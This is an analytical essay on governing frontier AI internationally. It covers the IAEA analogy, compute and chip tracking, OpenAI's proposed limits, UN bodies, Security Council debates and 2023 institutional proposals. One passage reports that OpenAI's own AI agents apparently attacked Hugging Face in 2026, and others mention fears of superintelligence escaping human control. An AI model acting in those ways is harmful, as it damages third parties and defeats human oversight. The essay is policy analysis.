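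The IAEA has no force of its own. Its inspectors enter a country with the government's agreement, and if the government breaks that agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea joined the agency in 1974 and left in 1994. It later expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and tested a bomb. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, which is why the agency later asked countries to accept wider access. Yukiya Amano, who led the agency, said in 2019 that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections, Quartz reports.

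OpenAI's version would have been stronger than the original in some ways.

| Element of OpenAI's proposal | What inspectors would have to examine | Nearest equivalent at the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting systems | The model and the records of its training | Visits to nuclear sites |
| Requiring audits | The company's internal controls | Checks of each country's accounts of its material |
| Testing compliance with safety standards | How the model behaves | Published safety standards, which national regulators can adopt |
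| Restricting deployment and setting security levels | Who uses the model and who can reach its weights | None; governments license and guard reactors |
| Tracking compute and energy | Chips, data centers and power supplies | Measuring uranium and plutonium |

An agency that could keep a finished product off the market would do the work of a national regulator. Governments have never given the IAEA the power to order them to close a reactor, so the phrase "something like an IAEA" understates how much authority they would have to give up.

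### How far are chips like uranium?

AI chips depend on fewer suppliers than nuclear technology does. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that coordinate nuclear exports. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. Chips are also easier to count than nuclear material, because inspectors can check whether a chip with a given serial number is present. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

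Finding undeclared chips is harder. Inspectors can detect traces of uranium by wiping a surface in a building, but chips are not radioactive. One of Ian Stewart's objections in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 was that AI is digital and difficult to detect. This objection is weaker for the largest training runs, which need conspicuous buildings and power supplies, than for a few hundred chips in a warehouse.

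The analogy is weaker on dual use. Most power reactors run on uranium containing 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb needs around 90 percent. An inspector can measure the difference in a sample but can't do the same with an H100, because the chip is identical whatever it is computing. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews a study of a 1987 treaty that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The study's lesson for AI is that engineers should make permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart before anyone negotiates a treaty about them.

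The comparison with nuclear inspection fails most clearly for the finished product. A theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium shows up in the records because the stock is 8 kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to do most of its work before and during training, and afterwards it would depend on the developer's security. OpenAI was right to include security among the authority's powers, though an international body would then be setting rules for private companies' computers.

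Governments built the first nuclear weapons and reactors, but private companies lead in AI and regard their methods as trade secrets. An international agency would therefore need access from the company as well as consent from the state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Belfield mentions as another model, already inspects private chemical plants. Chemical companies have secrets too, so the organisation may be a better precedent than the IAEA on this point.

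The treaty that gave the IAEA most of its inspections came 13 years after the agency was founded. Sastry and colleagues report that training compute grew 350-million-fold over a period of the same length. A compute threshold that diplomats chose at the start of such a period would be meaningless by the end, so an AI agency would need the power to change its own rules quickly. Countries rarely give an international body that power, because it means accepting obligations they haven't seen.

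The last difference is which countries would be inspected most. The NPT recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states and doesn't require them to accept inspections, though all five have opened some civilian sites to inspectors. Countries without nuclear weapons accept the most checks. OpenAI's authority would have inspected the leaders in AI, because only they would be above the threshold. Its first inspections would probably have been in the United States, whose government would have had to let foreigners examine the country's best AI laboratories.

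Later arrivals might still find the arrangement unfair, since they would need permission to develop what the leaders had developed without it. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, is closer than the IAEA to what OpenAI described. It would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international organization, but it failed. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same study argues that the NPT became possible only after both superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading further.

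### Critics and defenders

Hatz records strong criticism of the IAEA model in *Foreign Affairs*, *Foreign Policy*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *Vox* and the *Bulletin*. In the *Bulletin* in 2023, Rumtin Sepasspour argued that AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, and that its development is too fast and uncertain for the comparison to hold. Belfield lists Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, among the 2023 critics. Belfield blames some of the hostility on the proposers for not offering a detailed plan, and sorts the objections into three groups.

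One objection is that AI is intangible software. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for training, which needs expensive equipment and a great deal of power. He compares a training run to enriching uranium in centrifuges, a physical process that inspectors can watch. This is a good reply as long as better models need more compute. Belfield openly assumes they do, and says his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that. GPT-5, which Epoch thinks took less training compute than GPT-4.5, shows that the assumption can fail for at least a year or two.

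Another objection is that countries do not agree about the danger. By 1957 everybody knew what had happened at Hiroshima, but AI has had no comparable event. Belfield answers that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing new models will supply evidence about other dangers. Tests can show that a model helps people make weapons, but they are less likely to settle whether a future superintelligence would escape human control, which was OpenAI's reason for wanting the authority.

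The last objection, from a critic whom Belfield quotes, is that the IAEA has "already failed". Belfield replies that most assessments find the agency, which has 178 member states, remarkably successful at setting standards, promoting nuclear energy and noticing violations. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The NPT recognizes five of them as nuclear-weapon states, while India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea left it. So the inspections have worked fairly well for countries that stayed in the treaty. Whether that record would be good enough for AI depends on how much damage one violator could do. People have lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea for two decades, but Yudkowsky thinks they would not survive a single superintelligence.

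Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and few of them recommend copying the IAEA. Most of those that discuss it stress its limits, and many recommend combining features of several organizations, including ones for aviation and climate science. Several teams had published such designs by the end of 2023. In one of the reviewed studies, Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about checking compliance, concluding that the difficulties could shrink to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance.

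Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where it doesn't fit, because it gives people a vocabulary for rivalry between great powers and a warning about plans that failed, and it makes large proposals easier to discuss. She is right about scholarship, but a government deciding whether to pay for an inspectorate needs to know whether the inspections would work. The differences over dual use and copying are still serious for that decision.

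### From counting chips to measuring models

OpenAI has kept returning to the IAEA comparison. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said the world may need "something like the IAEA" that could respond rapidly to changing circumstances (Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*). In June, he and Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that OpenAI had "long believed" in an eventual international organization to coordinate the leading AI projects. They wanted it to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", but did not mention inspectors or tracking compute.

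A month later, Altman proposed a forum led by the United States that would set standards, analyze risks and give the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he named the IAEA as a model, along with aviation safety rules and financial standards. Offering technology in return for compliance resembles the IAEA's original bargain, but a forum under American leadership is open to the complaint that defeated the Baruch Plan. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data center.

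Meanwhile, OpenAI was writing that America should have more compute. In a document on its program for foreign governments, OpenAI lists among its principles extending "our technology leadership" and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. In May 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote to the leaders of Congress about the importance of "strategic compute" to national security. This position is compatible with international inspection, since a country can build data centers and let inspectors into them. But a government that regards its chips as strategic assets will be more reluctant to give foreigners a list of them.

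The company's most detailed requests have been for national rules, the second of its three steps. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed an American framework with CAISI, the government's center for AI standards, as the main safety institution. In September, Lehane asked Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) for mandatory requirements, based on capability, for only the few laboratories with the most capable systems. He also wanted compatible international standards for when development should slow or stop. Like Altman and Pachocki in June, he did not mention an international inspectorate or tracking compute. Twelve days later, OpenAI published a proposal for international standards that included new ways to track misalignment (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

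In October, Altman described three possible futures to his staff, according to accounts of a report in The Information. In one, a body like the IAEA would enforce safety standards. In another, the main labs would work together in an organization modeled on CERN, the European physics center. In the third, which he called terrible, one company would grow strong enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs". He reportedly favored the first (The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*). Inc. Russia adds that he complained of too few workable proposals for a speed limit, and that OpenAI planned to settle its position within a year.

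Pachocki offered one the next month. He proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at each of $N$ positions in a text, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

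A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki expected new transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. With the usual natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

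This revises the 2023 yearly growth limit by adding a unit of measurement and replacing yearly steps with safety milestones. Perplexity has an advantage over other tests of ability because developers can track it throughout a training run and stop before they exceed a limit. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of chips does not.

However, the same number can mean different things at different companies. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well and the sum in the formula is 700 for both, ignoring the minus sign. A company that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens gets a log-perplexity of 0.70, while one that divides it into 1,250 gets 0.56 and appears to have gone far past the limit. Dividing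 by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this if everyone used the same text and nobody had trained on it.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its own perplexity over time, but it calculated the figures with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. An inspector would have to run the model to check them. A developer that stayed out of the agreement would not report its perplexity, so governments would still need to track chips or power to find that developer.

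On 30 November, Altman and Brockman extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. In 2023 they had argued that superintelligence was too hard to stop, "so we have to get it right". Now they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build it than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*). InfoCom notes that they didn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

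## What did UN officials ask for, and what did the UN create?

Three weeks after OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspectorate, António Guterres said he would welcome an AI agency modeled on the IAEA. He did not ask for chip tracking. The UN has since set up an advisory body, a scientific panel and a forum for governments, none of which has the power to inspect a data center.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had already responded to the pause letter on 30 March 2023. It urged governments to carry out its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its members had adopted in 2021, but it didn't back a pause or propose a new body. The Recommendation covers topics such as privacy, human rights, mass surveillance and social scoring. It isn't legally binding, and because it sets no limit on training, a company could follow all of it and still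 train a model larger than GPT-4.

### What Guterres said in June 2023

On 12 June 2023, Guterres held a press conference to present proposals against disinformation on social media. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (Guterres, 2023), he said the alarm over generative AI was loudest among the people who had designed it, and that governments must take their warnings seriously. But he also said AI must not distract people from the harm digital technology was already doing. The UN's text of these remarks does not mention an agency or computing power.

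He told reporters afterwards that he was "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency modeled on the IAEA, according to VOA's *UN Chief Considering Watchdog Agency for AI*. He liked the IAEA because it was a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some limited regulatory functions. He also said he had no authority to create such an agency, which was up to the UN's 193 member states.

In other answers, he said that AI moves so fast that a new rule can be out of date the next day. He wanted governments, companies and others to keep producing "soft law", meaning non-binding norms and codes of conduct. Inspectors need fixed rules to check, and soft law of this kind would give them few, so these answers suggest that he was not thinking mainly of inspections.

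He also promised a scientific advisory board within days and a separate board on AI in September. *UN chief calls for coordinated global action on disinformation* (Lederer, 2023) reports his warning that governments and international organizations had not hired enough people with technical knowledge. In the same article, Heidi Beirich of the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism doubted the voluntary approach, saying that voluntary codes had failed to restrain social media companies and that the UN cannot pass legislation.

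Some reporters connected Guterres's words to OpenAI's proposal. A wire story, Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023), began by saying that he had backed a proposal by AI executives, and later explained that OpenAI wanted such an agency to track the use of computing power. Both statements have some basis, but a reader could easily conclude that Guterres wanted computing power tracked, when he had only praised the IAEA in general terms.

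### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

On 18 July 2023, Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three possible models: the IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards that national aviation authorities apply; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarizes research and has no power over anyone. Governments with very different aims could all have accepted this list.

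The new entity would help countries benefit from AI, reduce its risks, and run "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". This is the closest Guterres came in 2023 to asking for what OpenAI had proposed. He did not say what the mechanisms would monitor, and he did not mention compute or chips in the speech. Deccan Herald's *UN officials urge regulation of artificial intelligence* reported that he had called for a "global watchdog", which is stronger than his own words.

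Guterres told the Council that AI is hard to govern partly because AI tools can move around the world and leave very little trace, unlike nuclear material. Shavit had concluded from the same problem that governments should monitor chips instead, but Guterres did not draw that conclusion.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that private companies would probably keep deciding how AI developed because they had the sophisticated computers, data and money. He wanted governments to learn to test AI systems for dangerous abilities and flaws. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, he said that any approach that started with grand policy ideas and no good measurements would fail. This was a fair warning to anyone designing an agency, because nobody had standard tests for such systems in 2023.

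Among the states, Mozambique made the most specific request for monitoring. In the transcript, its deputy foreign minister says countries should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor the use of AI if credible evidence emerges that AI threatens human existence. The summary in the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* omits this condition and presents the evidence as already available. In both versions the treaty would cover the use of AI, and Mozambique did not ask anyone to count chips. The deputy minister mentioned computing power only as one of the resources poor countries lack. Gabon asked for a regulatory framework with "appropriate control mechanisms" but did not specify them.

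Other members gave reasons for going more slowly:

- **Brazil** thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a security issue, since most of its uses were civilian. It wanted the long-term discussion to take place in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote.
- **The United Arab Emirates** wanted common rules soon, but warned that rigid ones could hold back research in emerging economies.
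- **Russia** questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI before specialists had studied it further. It also said that governments had regulated digital technology too late and should reverse that trend.
- **China** supported a central coordinating role for the UN, but wanted each country to govern AI according to its own conditions. It accused some developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technology of others.
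- **The United States** promoted its voluntary declaration on military AI and warned governments not to use AI for censorship or repression. It did not endorse a new agency.

China did not name the American chip controls of October 2022, but it very likely had them in mind. A government that has just lost access to advanced chips has reason to suspect that a register of chips would help others enforce the restrictions. Yet China's representative also said that people must always be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". To trust such a pause, other countries would need some way to check that training had stopped.

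### The advisory body chooses lighter institutions

Guterres launched his High-Level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023. It had 39 members, according to Global News' *UN chief appoints advisory panel on international governance of AI* (2023). The United Nations (2023) listed the body's immediate tasks as building scientific agreement on the risks, helping use AI for development, and strengthening international cooperation.

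The advisory body's interim report that December divided the work of governing AI into seven functions, from studying where the technology was heading to holding countries to binding norms. It placed compute under the function of sharing resources, along with talent and data, and monitoring under a separate function that covered risks and incidents. OpenAI's leaders had suggested that inspectors monitor compute, but the report treated compute mainly as something that most countries needed more of.

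The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024 and made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to train officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The body did not recommend an inspectorate or a system for tracking compute. The fund would help poorer countries obtain computing power, because none of the world's 100 largest clusters able to train large models was in a developing country.

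The body chose these institutions because of the gaps it had found. It found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven prominent AI initiatives it examined outside the UN. The initiatives also overlapped, and governments often did not carry out what they had agreed. A forum open to all countries would include those 118, while an inspectorate for a few American and Chinese companies would not help most of them.

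The members did not rule out an agency. They wrote that states might need a stronger institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They recognized that waiting for a threat to appear could mean responding too late, but hoped that regular scientific assessments would provide enough warning. Whether the warning is enough depends on how quickly an assessment can lead to an agency, and the panel they recommended took almost two years to publish its first report.

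### What the Panel and the Dialogue can do

World leaders endorsed the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts and provides a "shared baseline of analysis" for governments, according to Global Issues' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter, co-chairs the panel.

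The Panel presented its first assessment in July 2026. Guterres called it a preliminary report that was honest about AI's promise and clear-eyed about the harm AI can cause. He told governments, "Do not wait," and gave his own view that any delay in agreeing on common rules would cost them and their citizens influence over where AI leads (United Nations, 2026).

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva the following week. According to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), such initiatives are meant to share expertise, promote common standards and give developing countries a stronger voice. Guterres wanted the next phase to turn these commitments into practical help for countries that lack AI.

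| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| High-Level Advisory Body (2023–2024) | Recommend institutions | Create them |
| Scientific Panel | Assess evidence and publish reports | Enter a laboratory or demand a company's records |
| Global Dialogue | Bring governments, companies and others together to compare policies | Make binding rules or check whether anyone follows them |
| Security Council | Bind every member state and impose sanctions | Act against the veto of any of its five permanent members |

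The Panel and the Dialogue also began without much money. The General Assembly had told Guterres to support them "within existing resources", while the UN was warning that its cash might run out in July, the month of the Dialogue. When a journalist raised this, Guterres replied that he had no doubt about finding funds for a purpose of global interest, according to a United Nations transcript. The day before the Panel presented its report, member states agreed on a trial basis that the UN must return unspent funds only when it has the cash. Experts who assess existing research can work on a small budget, but inspectors would need more money for laboratories and travel.

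Critics objected in July 2026 that the UN has no presence where companies build AI models. This is true, and it limits what the Panel can find out. Its experts can study released models and published research, but they have no right to see training runs in progress or models that companies use only internally. If a developer finds a dangerous ability and doesn't disclose it, the Panel may learn of it no sooner than the public.

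The reasons states gave in 2023 are a weak answer to this criticism. Brazil's concern for civilian uses and the Emirates' concern for emerging economies are good arguments against broad regulation, but weak ones against inspecting a few very large training clusters, because most countries have no such clusters. Russia's request for more scientific study is weaker now that a scientific panel exists. China's objection to exclusive clubs could even support a UN inspectorate, since the alternative might be one that the United States and its allies control.

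Consent is the harder obstacle because most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, and UN staff could enter their data centers only if those two governments let them in. Guterres could not have solved this by proposing a stronger agency. An institution with fewer powers at least gives other governments information while they wait, though they risk mistaking this for oversight.

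### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The Council returned to the subject on 23 September 2026, in a meeting chaired by the French foreign minister. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed its members. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He said his government would encourage AI and monitor it through the Department of Justice. Because the United States can veto Council resolutions, its opposition ruled out a binding Council decision to create an inspectorate.

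Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports that he also wanted common standards for testing models and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

The ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be easy to sign, but compliance would be hard to check. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons still has no inspectorate. Checking the AI ban would require access to what people ask AI models, or at least to the developers' records.

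Amodei also asked for ways to help states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. If two countries promised to limit training, tests of finished models would not reveal a forbidden run until it was over. To detect it earlier, the countries would need information about chips, power or training logs, as the compute proposals of 2023 had assumed. But in press accounts of his speech, Amodei did not call for a register of chips or a UN inspectorate.

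Altman said international cooperation was necessary and that governments answerable to their people should shape the most important decisions. He also told the Council that companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again. Bengio thought governments should not rely on that. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying, "The race is not a law of nature." He blamed the race on the companies' own choices and urged governments to set binding international rules.

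AI agents had attacked Delangue's company earlier in the year, and he wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing such incidents. But he thought the biggest risk was that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI while everyone else went without, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He therefore defended open-source models, which anyone can copy and run. An agency would have little control over such models after training.

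The Council's members disagreed about how to respond.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most, were meanwhile holding their own talks. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, their officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The United States announced such a channel the next day, together with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

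A channel for reporting incidents is much weaker than the inspections OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023. Each government decides what to report and can report only what it knows. Finding out who caused an incident can take days. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the victim had been Chinese, the American government might have had nothing to tell Beijing for nine days. A register of chips would not have helped, because the agents were already running on OpenAI's authorized computers.

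A country attacked by another country's AI agents might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick message through the channel could still persuade it not to retaliate. The two governments could also use the talks to discuss limits on training if they ever want them. Trump has accepted talks with China but rejected global control, so such limits are more likely to begin in these talks than at the UN. The other 191 UN members would then have no part in negotiating them, but would share the risk if the limits failed.

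## Which international AI institutions did researchers propose in 2023?

While diplomats debated whether the UN should have an AI agency, researchers worked out what such an agency would do. In the second half of 2023 they divided the work of an "IAEA for AI" into separate jobs, such as assessing risks, writing safety standards, inspecting data centers and sharing the technology with poorer countries. Some researchers assigned these jobs to different bodies, while others proposed a single laboratory that would build advanced AI for the whole world.

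### From eight functions to four institutions

The best-known classification comes from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which lists eight functions that governments might need to carry out together. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building agreement on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The team, which included Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, grouped the functions that fit together into four institutions.

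A **Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to assess what AI can do and how dangerous it is, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate change. One difficulty was that little research existed on the risks of advanced AI, whereas the IPCC's latest assessment at the time had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Governments might also try to steer the findings. Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission with broad political representation could reach a consensus, and suggested that less formal panels might be needed instead.

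An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did. Its models include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the IAEA, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), through which governments set rules against money laundering. Checks could range from countries reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, to auditors examining each country's laws and how well it enforces them, to detecting and inspecting large data centers. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. They also worried that standards would lag behind the technology, that countries would see no reason to join, and that nobody could draw a stable line between AI that needs international control and AI that billions of people already use.

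A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would buy or develop advanced AI and make it available to countries that could not afford their own. It could be modeled on Gavi, a partnership that funds vaccines for poor countries, or on the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel. But a country without reliable electricity or trained engineers would gain little from access, and a general-purpose AI model that helps a health ministry may also help someone make a weapon.

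An **AI Safety Project** would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need to study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would be modeled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. AI companies might refuse to share their newest models for fear of theft. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how developers build the systems.

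Ho and colleagues also match each function to the purposes it serves. They think standards clearly help to make AI development safe, but give monitoring and control of inputs only a "maybe" for that purpose. They reverse these ratings for managing rivalry between countries. A government can use international standards to prevent accidents at home without a foreign inspector, but it needs inspectors, or some other check, when it suspects that a rival will gain by ignoring the standards.

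They leave control of inputs mainly for later, when falling costs might let many more people train a dangerous model. They cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost $1 million in 2027. They surveyed existing bodies and found none monitoring compliance internationally. The only controls on inputs they found were American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on chip exports.

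### Seven functions, and an agency that fits four of them

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models by function. The table gives one existing body, one AI proposal and one objection for each model.

| Function | Existing example | Proposal for AI | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI | The IPCC had almost two decades of earlier assessments to build on |
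| Political consensus and norms | G7, OECD | International Agency for AI | A large membership may agree only on weak rules |
| Coordination of policy | ICAO | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards may come too slowly |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | OpenAI's authority for superintelligence | Countries may never agree to such close oversight |
| Emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board | Help may arrive after the damage |
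| Joint research | CERN | AI Safety Project | Safety researchers have no single agreed goal |
| Sharing of benefits and access | Gavi | Frontier AI Collaborative | Sharing may spread dangerous technology |

Maas and Villalobos classify institutions by function, so one organization can appear in several categories. They use the IAEA or its work as an example for four of the seven. The agency coordinates policy by setting standards and enforces restrictions through inspections. A 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a model for emergency response, and the agency's fuel reserve is a model for sharing benefits with conditions attached.

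A call for an "IAEA for AI" could therefore mean any of these jobs. OpenAI's leaders meant mostly inspection and enforcement. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, also wanted an institution like the IAEA to share AI's benefits with poorer countries. Ian Stewart objected to copying the agency's inspections and preferred its advisory missions, in which outside experts assess whether a country's regulators are ready for a nuclear program. Similar missions for AI could start without a chip register or visits to data centers.

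Separating the jobs lets governments begin with the ones they can agree on, as the UN did when it set up a scientific panel and a forum for discussion but no inspectorate. But separation can lose the bargain that joined the IAEA's jobs, in which countries accepted checks partly because the agency would help them use nuclear energy. If one body offers access to AI without conditions and another asks to inspect data centers, a country can take the access and refuse the inspectors. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to the Collaborative's technology depend on accepting the rules, which would restore part of that bargain.

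Maas and Villalobos also caution that creating a new institution is only one way to govern AI internationally. Governments can also rely on national laws that affect companies abroad, apply existing international law, or give existing organizations new tasks. In recent years they have often preferred to extend existing arrangements, and the United States has moved away from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Most of the 49 proposals therefore depended on governments creating new institutions, which they had been doing less often.

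### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Each government would license and inspect the AI companies on its territory, and the organization would check whether the government had adopted the international standards and could enforce them.

Aviation already works roughly like this. ICAO audits how well countries oversee their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground planes, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has a strong reason to regulate them properly.

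For AI, Trager and colleagues would replace landing rights with trade. Members could refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to those countries. Suppose that $V$ is what a country earns each year by exporting products that contain AI, $s$ is the share it earns in certified countries, $K$ is the yearly cost of losing access to imported chips, and $C$ is the yearly cost of meeting the standards. If lost sales cannot go elsewhere, trade alone gives the country a reason to join when

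$$sV + K > C.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's exports ($V$) are worth $20 billion and joining costs ($C$) $3 billion, leaving chips aside. If certified countries buy 10 percent of the exports, staying out costs $2 billion a year, so the country stays out. If two of its larger customers become certified and the share rises to 40 percent, staying out costs $8 billion, so the country joins. Its own restrictions then increase $s$ for the countries still outside. If staying out also meant losing chips, the country would have reason to reconsider even at 10 percent.

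Punishing an outsider also hurts the countries that stop trading with it, so each member would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Members would then punish outsiders by default, and stopping would take political effort. This has worked in some areas of shipping. But they acknowledge that an agreement with this requirement would be harder to launch, and that if one important market left, others might follow and the agreement could weaken or collapse.

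Some evidence supports using trade in this way. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended economic and social effects. Still, a customs officer can see which airline owns a plane but not which AI model helped design a car or write its software. The organization would need records covering the whole supply chain, like those used to track certified timber from forest to shop, and software is easier to relabel than timber.

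The scheme also gives the biggest countries the weakest reason to join, though it works best once they have. Trager and colleagues reproduce figures for private investment in AI in 2022, when American companies received $47.4 billion, Chinese companies $13.4 billion, and British companies, in third place, $4.4 billion. A threat to cut off trade would be serious for Britain, but the United States could probably do more harm to the other members than they could do to it.

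The proposed organization would offer more secrecy than an inspectorate. The companies' own national regulators would enter their laboratories, so foreign officials would have fewer chances to learn how to build the models. Countries with little AI industry could ask the organization to monitor companies for them instead of training their own experts. All countries would have access to a market with consistent rules.

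As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a license to develop and deploy any model that takes more than $10^{24}$ FLOP of computation to train. Before training, a company would tell its regulator what data, method and hardware it planned to use, and the regulator would need the technical means to check that the company used that hardware. Trager and colleagues also recommend exploring a register of who owns AI chips, but they treat it as optional.

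The scheme's largest omission is AI that a government builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defense. The researchers deliberately covered only the rest, which they call civilian AI. They expected military agreements to take much longer and hoped civilian rules would provide practice. That order is reasonable, but a government could easily shield a favored project from the rules by taking it over.

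### A single laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that member countries jointly run one secure, safety-focused laboratory and share the benefits fairly. Instead of supervising many developers, members would forbid all other development of advanced AI. Companies could still build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks.

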